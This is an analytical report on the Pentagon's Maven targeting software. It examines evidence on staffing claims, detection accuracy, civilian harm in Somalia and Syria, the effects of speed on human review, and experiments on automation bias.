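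It is unclear which language model Maven uses now. In March 2026, American forces were still using Claude against Iran, although the Pentagon had just designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over limits on the model's use. The Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua reports in *Це доступно кожному* that OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI have current Pentagon contracts but Anthropic does not. Maven offered users several companies' models as early as 2025, so the Pentagon can change models without replacing the platform. However, a new model may make different mistakes, and analysts who have learned where Claude tends to go wrong would have to learn the new model's weaknesses.

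### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known claim about Maven is that 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The figure has a better source than most claims about military software. It comes from an analysis of the corps's work by CSET, a Georgetown research center, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, neither of which sells Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) presents the analysis.

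The claim about 20 people applies to only part of targeting. C4ISRNET, a military-technology news site, reported in 2024 that the comparison was with the "time-critical target cell" of the Iraq invasion, a type of cell that handles targets that appear during operations and need a quick response. CSET's *The Maven Smart System and the Future of Military AI* (2024) summarizes the achievement in terms of artillery. The tasks include collecting and processing data, requesting and granting permission to fire, and matching munitions to targets, but not the 72-hour planning cycle for air strikes.

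Whitworth also made the claim stronger when repeating it. CSET found that the corps could match the earlier cell's performance, while Whitworth said that the 20-person team had exceeded it.

Even in the narrow version, it is hard to say how much of the saving in personnel comes from AI. Nineteen years separate the two teams, and over that time the Army also improved its networks, sensors and digital messaging. Much of what Maven does is clerical and needs little AI. The 2003 cell was also working during an invasion, and the United States was not fighting a war of that size in 2022. The count is of military personnel in the targeting team, so it probably leaves out the engineers who maintain the software and the workers who labelled the training images.

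The comparison's main limitation as evidence about human judgment is that it measures labour and pace. It shows how few people can sustain a given flow of targets, and the corps's ultimate goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour also measured pace. To assess the quality of the decisions, researchers would need to know how many targets were what staff believed they were, how often someone rejected a proposal, and whether those rejections were correct.

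The effect of the reduction on judgment is unclear because the published totals do not show how many of the other 1,980 people did clerical work and how many assessed targets. If most of them were copying coordinates from one system to another, the corps lost little and removed a source of error. CSET described the process without Maven as manual, inefficient and prone to mistakes, which supports this reading. If several hundred of them were studying images and questioning what they showed, the corps also lost people who might have noticed that a supposed depot was a grain store.

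### How accurate is the software?

According to press reports from 2024, Maven's computer vision correctly identified about 60% of objects in tests, while human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified 84%. In bad conditions, the software's rate fell below 30%. Airwars cites western Iraq, where weather can abruptly change how the desert looks, and lists snow, dense foliage and decoys as other problems.

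Manson's 2026 book gives more figures for earlier models. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays that the first generation detected less than 30% of objects in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. *Point, click, destroy* reports from the book that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle rather than dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the models did badly with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Engineers can correct such failures with more pictures, but training a single algorithm may take 10,000 accurately labelled pictures.

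None of these figures covers the models that American forces used against Iran in 2026, which may well be better. The pattern in the older results still matters because wars often start in places where the software has rarely been used. In such a war, accuracy would be lowest in the opening days, when staff also know least about what errors to expect and have the most targets to process.

A detection rate measures the share of real objects that the software finds. Users also need to know what share of its detections are wrong. Software that finds 60 of 100 military vehicles might raise five false alarms or 500, and the false alarms matter more to civilians.

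The effect on human judgment depends on how analysts use the boxes. Suppose a set of pictures contains 100 military vehicles and the 2024 rates apply, so the software finds 60 and an unaided analyst finds 84. An analyst who searches every picture and then also looks at the boxes will find at least 84. If the analyst's misses are unrelated to the software's, the total is about 94, because the analyst would miss only 16% of the 40 vehicles that the software missed. An analyst who looks only at the boxes saves the most labour but can find no more than 60, at least 24 fewer than without the software.

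### The vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Three hundred metres away, two friends were driving Barakat, a 35-year-old farm labourer, home from work at an olive press. Most American surveillance was pointing at the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed the two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand.

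Shabibi draws this account from Barakat's interview with NPR and from Manson's book, which first made Maven's role in the raid public. The American military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, classifies the evidence as press reporting only.

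This detection would count as a success in an accuracy test because the software found a vehicle that was there. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was treating the vehicle as a threat, and on the public evidence, a person made it. The software presented the commander with a choice that would probably not have arisen otherwise, but it left the commander to judge who was in the vehicle. Nobody outside the military knows what else the commander could see, how long there was to decide, or whether the screen showed anything more than the presence of a vehicle. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the commander weighed the detection or simply acted on it.

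Barisha also suggests that better detection may not mean fewer mistakes. When software detects more vehicles, a commander has more chances to strike an enemy whom people would have overlooked, but also to strike a farm worker. Which happens more often depends on how well people then establish who is inside each vehicle.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

One case cannot show whether Maven made civilian harm more or less likely. In November 2026, Airwars and the news site The Intercept tried to get closer to an answer by looking at Somalia. Maven's algorithms were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from there, and the American base at Baledogle received the software in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in the country since 2007. The investigation compared its records for the two years before that December with those for the two years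 after. Bot Mutiny gives the results:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike (calculated from the rows above) | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths comes from the rise in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths come from the higher toll per strike. The change in the last row, from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), is suggestive but rests on small numbers. Even if the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap of that size could arise by chance roughly one time in four.

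Other changes in those years could explain much of the increase. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which lifted stricter Obama-era rules. Under the old rules, commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors became more involved. The looser rules applied throughout the period after Maven's arrival but for only about nine months of the period before it, so they would push the figures in the same direction as any effect of the software.

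Maven could have contributed even if it made no identification errors. Its purpose was to find more targets and to act on them faster, so its developers hoped for more strikes. It may also have increased the effect of the looser rules by supplying targets that those rules allowed commanders to attack. But the figures would look much the same if Maven had done almost nothing in its first two years, which is quite possible for a first-generation product.

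The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), is accurate about the order of events, but readers could easily take it to mean that AI caused the rise. Shabibi's article acknowledges the other factors and concludes only that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or improved accuracy. The Somali figures support that more modest conclusion.

A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and it may not always know. In February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said Maven had helped identify the targets. One strike in that operation killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi,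 a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian.

When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI in that case, a spokesperson first said there was no indication anyone had used it in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those Moore had described. If that is true, the military cannot learn from its own strikes whether Maven makes mistakes more or less likely.

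### Could better detection spare civilians?

People made terrible targeting mistakes before Maven. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. A fair assessment has to compare Maven with human staffs who make such errors, and software could plausibly prevent some of them.

CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) makes the most careful version of this argument. CNA, a research organization that advises the American military, reviewed thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to learn how the harm happened, then asked where AI might help. In one incident, a pilot matched a threat report to the wrong location and attacked a place where there were civilians and friendly troops. A display that marks friendly forces and protected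 sites, as Maven does with blue boxes, might have warned the pilot in time.

Starting from past accidents is sound because it ties each proposed tool to a known cause of death. A Lawfare commentary, written after the 2026 strike on an Iranian school, argues more broadly that the American military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm. It blames a deeply flawed process for selecting targets. Palantir's spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

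Better detection, though, can spare civilians only if the software is trained to find the right things. Maven's developers trained it to recognize military objects, and a model good at finding tanks may be poor at detecting a family in a courtyard. Even a correct warning helps only if someone receives it before the strike and is free to call the strike off. At Barisha, the useful information would have been that the men in the vehicle were farm workers on their way home, which better vehicle detection could not have revealed.

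The gain in accuracy also has to be large enough to offset any increase in the number of strikes. In Somalia, strikes rose from 64 to 153, so the average number of civilian deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% to keep the total from rising. If the software had cut civilian deaths per strike by a third, a commander could have truthfully reported that strikes were safer, but more civilians would still have died than before.

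## Why do armed forces want targets found and struck faster, and what does speed do to judgment?

Armed forces want to shorten the delay between finding a target and striking it because many targets move and because they expect their opponents to get faster too. Many of the figures for AI decision support instead measure how many targets a staff can handle in a day. A staff might strike a moving missile launcher within minutes of finding it and still handle only ten targets a day. Handling many targets a day limits the checking of all of them, whereas a short delay limits it only for the few that cannot wait.

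### Boyd's loop

The best-known theory of speed in war comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist. He described combat as a contest in which each side repeatedly observes what is happening, orients itself by working out what that means, decides what to do, and acts. The action changes the situation, so the side has something new to observe. Military writers call this cycle the OODA loop, after the initials of its four steps.

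One of Boyd's examples was the Korean War, in which American F-86 pilots beat MiG-15s that could climb faster and fly higher. He attributed this partly to the F-86's bubble canopy, which let the pilot see more, and its powered controls, which let the pilot switch manoeuvres faster. A pilot who completes the loop faster changes the situation before the opponent has responded to the last change, so the opponent keeps reacting to outdated information.

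The same hope helped launch Maven. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that Bob Work, then deputy defense secretary, wanted processes fast enough to get ahead of an adversary's thinking. Dorsey expects that attempts to speed up the loop will bring more AI into targeting, including into judgments about proportionality.

Boyd himself gave most weight to the second step, orientation. In his fullest diagram of the loop, from the mid-1990s, orientation depends on culture, inherited traits and past experience, as well as on new information and how people analyse it. It also guides what they look for next. If a pilot mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy, turning more quickly does not correct the mistake.

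A test of whether faster means better should therefore look at orientation. Suppose software detects lorries at the warehouse within seconds and sends the strike order within seconds of an officer's approval. If an analyst still has an hour to work out why lorries come at night, the staff has sped up observing and acting without rushing orientation. But if the software also labels the building an ammunition depot and the officer has one minute to decide, most of the orientation happened earlier, when developers trained the software on pictures of other places. The staff may complete the loop faster than the enemy and still be wrong about the building.

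The loop also corrects mistakes only when people learn the results of their actions. A pilot usually sees within seconds whether a turn worked, but a targeting staff may wait days for a damage assessment. The faster the staff nominates targets, the more it will nominate on a mistaken assumption before discovering the error. If analysts wrongly treat night-time lorries at a building as a sign of ammunition, and take three days to discover the mistake, they will have nominated 30 such buildings at a rate of ten a day, or 150 at 50 a day.

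### Targets that move

The strongest reason to strike faster is that some targets move. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), by Matthew Fecteau, a U.S. Army lieutenant colonel, gives an example from the 1991 war against Iraq, when Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove away before American forces could strike them. A late strike on such a launcher wastes a bomb and may hit people who have since arrived at the same spot.

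The older planning process was too slow. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led AI-enabled targeting at the XVIII Airborne Corps, told Breaking Defense (2021) that the corps used to plan strikes 24, 48 and 72 hours ahead. He later said that AI had cut decision time in one exercise from as much as five hours to one and had improved accuracy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* adds that the corps could complete the special review for sensitive targets within two hours.

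One or two hours may be enough for a person to form a view, but some claims involve much shorter times. Manson tells Bateman that early in the war in Ukraine, sometimes only seconds passed between Americans finding something and Ukrainians acting against it. In the interview with Hendrix, Manson relays a claim by Central Command that AI has cut some processes from days and hours to as little as seconds. The claim doesn't specify which processes, and this matters because retrieving a grid reference in seconds is harmless, but a person needs far longer to work out whether a truck is carrying soldiers or farm workers.

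The argument for striking quickly because targets move does not apply to much of a target list. A warehouse, for example, stays in place. The enemy might empty it, so the staff cannot wait forever, but delaying the strike another few hours for more checking would usually lose little military advantage.

The argument that the enemy is getting faster applies more widely. A commander whose guns take an hour to respond may lose them to an enemy whose guns take ten minutes. Manson describes a fear in the Pentagon that a country without AI would lose a war with China. But Manson points out that American documents discussed the subject before Chinese ones did, and thinks Americans partly invented the fear to justify their own programme. If each side speeds up because it expects the other to, both can have less time to check targets without either gaining a lasting lead. This gives governments a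 reason to negotiate limits, but it offers little help to a commander already under fire.

### Knowledge for the next strike

Special operations forces added another reason for speed. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American units hunted armed networks with a six-step cycle:

- Find: identify a person and the area where they may be.
- Fix: establish exactly where they are and when.
- Finish: capture or kill them.
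- Exploit: examine phones and papers from the site and question prisoners.
- Analyse: work out what this material reveals about the rest of the network.
- Disseminate: pass the findings to people who can use them, often for the next raid.

Members of a network change phones and houses once they hear of a raid, so an address found in that raid may be useless the next day. The faster a unit analyses what it has seized, the more raids it can carry out before the information goes out of date.

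Many of these raids are "direct action", American doctrine's term for short strikes and other small offensive operations by special operations forces in hostile, closed or diplomatically sensitive places. These operations aim to seize, destroy, capture, exploit, recover or damage a designated target, so they can include rescuing a hostage as well as killing someone.

Unlike the dynamic targeting sequence, the special operations cycle has no named steps for validation and approval, although the forces using it still have to do both. It also works less well when the "finish" is an air strike, because a bomb usually destroys the material that would have shown whether the unit had the right person, whereas a raiding party can bring back phones and prisoners.

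Staff who do such work can come to value knowledge mainly for the strikes it permits. They call a report "actionable" if it gives them a name and a location. A report on why a town's farmers distrust the army may matter more to the outcome of the war, but it doesn't identify a target. Manson says that Cukor, who ran Project Maven, imagined a white dot on a digital map that a user could click to get the coordinates for a strike. Locations, objects and times are easy to attach to such a dot, but much of what an officer needs to judge a strike is harder to record.

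The dot that marks the warehouse may not show the people nearby. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* shows how this can happen in an openly fictional story about an army watching a town. In one month, algorithms flag twelve sites of unusual activity in satellite images as potential targets. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go, and it is flagged before anyone has established who uses it. The story is not evidence about any real army, and a proper target folder would include an estimate of civilian harm. But a casualty figure leaves out much of what an analyst would need to know about the people in the building.

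The strike can also lose its purpose. If the commander has cancelled the river crossing, the warehouse may still be a real depot, but destroying it will no longer achieve the original aim. Bateman, who used to work in the Pentagon, recalls that it treated body counts as a sign of success in past wars. Manson replies that software used only for speed and scale will help an armed force hit many targets but won't help it judge whether the enemy will go on fighting, which Russia misjudged before invading Ukraine. Manson thinks the hard part is now deciding what to ask of the AI, which people have to do.

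Finally, the entry may be out of date. Speed can help if staff use it to recheck old entries as well as to add new ones. The U.S. Army's *Fighting the Enemy Not the Plan* describes an exercise in which III Armored Corps held "targeting refinement boards", where staff looked for changes on the battlefield and updated targets within the 24-hour air tasking cycle. In the warehouse example, such a board might look at a new photograph and find that the lorries have stopped coming.

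### From 1,000 targets a day to 5,000

GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) attributes to Manson the claim that language models raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites Manson's book, in which an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency says that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Both claims describe a fivefold increase, so they may well have the same origin, in which case they do not confirm each other.

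The word "process" is also vague. It could mean anything from adding an entry to preparing an order, though it probably does not mean "strike", because American forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Manson tells Bateman only that the language models speed up the steps leading to a quick decision.

Simple arithmetic shows what such an increase could do to review:

review time per target = number of reviewers × shift length ÷ number of nominations

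Suppose 20 reviewers each work one 12-hour shift a day, for a total of 240 hours. If they receive 1,000 nominations a day, they can spend an average of 14.4 minutes on each. If the number rises to 5,000, the average falls to 2.9 minutes, and the headquarters would need 100 reviewers to restore it. These figures are hypothetical because outsiders do not know how many people review Maven's output or how many of the targets it processes reach them.

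In some ways the example overstates the time available, because it assumes that reviewers take no breaks and that only one of them looks at each target. If an analyst and a lawyer from the same group of 20 both had to examine each target, they would have about 1.4 minutes apiece. A single commander who approved all 5,000 targets during a 12-hour shift would have less than nine seconds for each.

In another way it is too harsh, because reviewers need not give every nomination the same attention. If they could reject 4,000 weak ones in a minute each, they would have 10.4 minutes for each of the remaining 1,000. A hasty rejection may let an enemy gun escape, but a hasty acceptance is more dangerous because it can lead to the bombing of a grain store. Quick sorting therefore protects civilians only if reviewers reject doubtful targets or set them aside for a longer look.

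GZERO Media also relays Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but later changed his mind. As potential targets appeared on the screen, he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This is one soldier's experience, told second-hand, and it does not establish how many of the targets were wrong. If they were tanks in open country, accepting every one might have been correct. It is more troubling that he could not see the reasons, because without them even 14 minutes per target might not have helped him much.

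GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine*, which summarizes a longer interview with Manson, extends the claim to operators in general, describing them as "increasingly" clicking accept. One targeter's experience cannot establish a trend, but it does show that someone who starts as a sceptic can still fall into the habit of clicking accept.

Before these figures appeared, the XVIII Airborne Corps had set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reported. In June 2023, it held an exercise named after that number to test whether its data was ready. If 20 soldiers shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be plenty for choosing between two available guns. But a goal of decisions per hour counts every decision equally, whether it concerns a gun's ammunition or what a building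 is.

### Where does the saved time go?

Supporters of faster targeting can reply that the old process left little time for judgment. CSIS quotes Cukor's estimate that, before these technologies, staff spent 97% of their time assembling data and only 3% analysing it. He was speaking loosely in an interview, but his figures allow an estimate of how much time software could free for analysis.

Take the same 20 reviewers, and suppose that before computer vision brought its tenfold gain they handled 100 targets a day. Three per cent of their 14,400 minutes is 432 minutes, or 4.3 minutes of analysis per target. Now suppose, very generously, that software takes over all the gathering of data:

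| | Targets a day | Share of time spent on analysis | Analysis per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 3% | 4.3 minutes |
| With computer vision | 1,000 | 100% | 14.4 minutes |
| With language models as well | 5,000 | 100% | 2.9 minutes |

In this example, the first increase in pace leaves reviewers more than three times as long to think about each target as they had before AI, and the second leaves them less time than they had before. They have more time per target than before only while they handle fewer than about 3,300 targets a day. Supporters and critics could therefore both be right about the same software at different workloads. The real threshold would be lower, because staff still have to gather some data themselves. They also learn about a place while gathering data, but the calculation counts none of that time as useful.

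CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because users can direct the system's work and check the AI's labels on the platform. This does not establish whether a busy staff would have time to check them. CSET similarly thinks AI could save time and labour in planning air operations while maintaining quality and human judgment. It is proposing a tool, however, so there is no evidence here of how commanders would use the time saved.

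No published study appears to have measured how a targeting staff uses the time that software saves. Indirect evidence suggests that much of it is used to handle more targets or reduce staff. The XVIII Airborne Corps advertised that 20 people could do what had once taken 2,000, and it set a goal for the number of decisions. The refinement boards and O'Callaghan's claim of better accuracy are evidence against this, but both come from exercises. In a war, a commander with a long list of targets has a strong incentive to use a spare hour for another strike, because superiors can see the strike, while an hour of checking that finds no mistake may look wasted.

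The Pentagon could learn more from its own records about whether software frees people to deliberate. Researchers could compare how long users took to accept an entry after opening it, and whether they opened the reports behind it, before and after language models came into use. If the median review fell from ten minutes to two while the rejection rate also fell, the claim that software gives people more time to deliberate would be hard to defend.

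People need time to disagree as well as to check facts. Fecteau, who thinks human judgment remains central to American targeting, warns that AI recommendations can seem so certain that staff may fall into groupthink, confirming the software's reasoning when they should challenge it. Yet Fecteau also says people are responsible for judging and deciding "at machine speed". A lawyer who doubts that the warehouse is a depot needs time to ask an analyst, and the analyst needs time to look again, but neither has that time if everyone works at the software's pace.

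The campaigner Anna Hehir argues in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026) that people find it harder to catch errors as connected systems become faster. An intelligence summary with an invented detail could lead to a recommendation that somebody approves within seconds. Hehir adds that AI can produce more data than people can process. Armed forces could end up replacing a backlog of unwatched video with a backlog of target nominations.

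### The September 2026 hearing

Witnesses raised these concerns in Congress on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of a bipartisan human-rights body in the House of Representatives. They said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, and warned that targeting could move faster than people can confirm that a target is what the AI system claims (Oliverio, 2026).

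The arithmetic of review makes that warning plausible, but testing it would take data from real operations. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a hearing notice from the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, which are best placed to know how long reviewers spend on each target.

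War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* agrees that Western armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight while targeting at machine speed, because they designed it for decisions made at human speed. It recommends that they redesign oversight, and that allied governments agree now on which judgments must remain human and use the same AI technology to improve the checks.

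One possible redesign would limit nominations to the number that staff can review. If a headquarters with the same 20 reviewers required at least 15 minutes for each target, it could accept no more than 960 nominations a day, however many the software produced. The staff would miss some real targets, and a commander might reasonably relax the limit during an enemy attack. But the limit would not have to delay a strike on a moving missile launcher, because reviewers could examine the launcher before the warehouse.

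## Do people who receive a machine's recommendation still judge for themselves?

Giving reviewers 15 minutes for each target protects people only if they use the time to form their own view. Experiments with cadets, civilians and serving soldiers have produced different results on how often people do this. Some participants kept to a correct answer when software contradicted it, while others abandoned most of their decisions because a robot disagreed at random. The tasks probably account for part of the difference, since only some let people check the evidence again.

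### Two opposite mistakes

Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on output that is wrong. An officer might approve a strike on a warehouse because the software labels it a depot, although a photograph in the target folder shows sacks of grain. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alert. An analyst might miss an enemy gun in plain view because the software hasn't drawn a box around it.

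The Modern War Institute uses the term "accept-and-forget thinking" for military leaders' tendency, when information arrives quickly, to assume that the machine has already vetted it and move on without checking. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* traces the problem to the software's main benefit, which is that it takes over mental work. Armed forces buy it for that reason, but users may hand over their judgment as well as the sorting of information.

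The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. This can also kill civilians, for example if a commander dismisses a correct warning that a building is a clinic.

An analyst can usually agree with the software without being biased. Suppose the software identifies 95% of buildings correctly and an analyst working alone identifies 80%. The analyst would make fewer mistakes by accepting every label than by ignoring them all. An analyst shows bias by accepting a wrong label when the available evidence would have exposed the error. To measure this bias, researchers need to know the correct labels, which they do in experiments but seldom in war.

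### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Two accidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq come up repeatedly in this debate. American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the losses partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The accidents are therefore an imperfect example of automation bias. A crew that trusts the machine under standing procedures may be doing what its superiors trained it to do, in which case the people who chose the procedures made much of the mistake.

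In the second accident, in July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) use it as an example of algorithm aversion in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

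That account goes further than the U.S. Navy's inquiry, which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. The inquiry found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending and sending a military code, and took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Aegis supplied the altitude and the signals, but the crew had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. They misread or misreported correct data, which is different from considering a correct recommendation and refusing it. The case is still a good reason not to assume that a human decision corrects a machine's errors, because here the people introduced the error.

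### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that tested future officers for these mistakes. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course at the United States Military Academy at West Point, and 236 completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022 as part of Horowitz and Kahn's larger survey.

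The task was to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile:

1. Participants learned three identifying features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.
2. They did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right.
3. They then did ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds, in which part of the aircraft was hard or impossible to see.
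4. After each answer, a "team member" usually offered a recommendation, and they could keep their answer or change it.

The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and it was either right or wrong. The adviser was described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. These three factors made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and could not change their answers.

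In the five easier rounds, participants could check the picture against the guide. Kahn and colleagues used only these rounds for the main comparison, and only when participants had advice from the AI.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong recommendation | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to a correct recommendation | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
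| Estimated rate of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The second and fourth rows both show how often people followed wrong advice, but with different denominators. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right. The 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model that covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, skill in the practice rounds, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The uncertainty ranges for these two estimates, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap.

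Even the higher rates understate how often people gave way to wrong advice, because participants had sometimes already made the same mistake as the AI and had no reason to switch. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public 52%. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, wrong advice contradicted a correct answer in those same percentages of cases. On that assumption, when the AI contradicted a correct answer, cadets gave it up roughly one time in ten and members of the public roughly one time in three.

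The third row is harder to trust. Kahn and colleagues treat it as the rate of algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But if the advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, 229 refusals would mean that they rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten, which is hard to believe of people who got 77% of the practice rounds right. The 229 probably include many rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The 44.4% and 45.1% are therefore poor measures of aversion. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

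### Why did the cadets do better?

The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is better supported than the figure for aversion, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and lessons on AI may have helped. The cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI and held more cautious views of it. The share of the public who agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans was 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed.

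The statistical model gives little support to the idea that knowledge of AI protected people from following wrong advice. If it had, people who knew more would have followed such advice less often, whichever group they belonged to, but neither background in AI nor attitudes to it predicted who followed it. Belonging to the West Point group was the only significant predictor. This could reflect training, but it could also reflect the kind of person who gets into West Point or the three years between the surveys, when AI tools became much more familiar.

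Skill may also matter. The public got 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from almost anybody. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of ability.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. That would be sensible outside the experiment, but here the advice was randomly right or wrong whatever the description said. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing that they could not check, so a supplier that overstated its test results could mislead them in the same way.

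The experiment leaves out much of what an officer faces. Participants always had to answer before seeing any advice, so the experiment could not measure errors of omission. Nobody's life depended on the answers, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes. The software was also wrong far more often than any system an army would keep using. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen 99 correct nominations may not look closely at the hundredth, so the 8.3% rate could underestimate the errors people would make with an accurate system.

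### A little knowledge

The comparison group came from a larger survey of about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between.

The results fit that pattern. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice in an estimated 20% of cases, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. People also switched more often in harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice.

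These percentages count every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a fall from 25% to 16% doesn't by itself show better judgment. Someone who ignored all advice, including good advice, would score zero. The estimate for the top of the scale is also based on few people. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly, and three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a background scale that runs from 0 to 1. The rise among people who know a little about AI is better supported and more relevant to an army that plans to give its officers a short course.

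### A robot that guessed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulations of drone strikes in which people deferred to the machine much more often. One had 135 participants from a university and the other had 423 online. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, one after another, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then came back without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which it had been. A robot gave its opinion, and the participants answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

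The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but it actually agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment, and from 65.0% to 41.3%, worse than chance, in the second. They reversed their decisions on whether to kill at similar rates.

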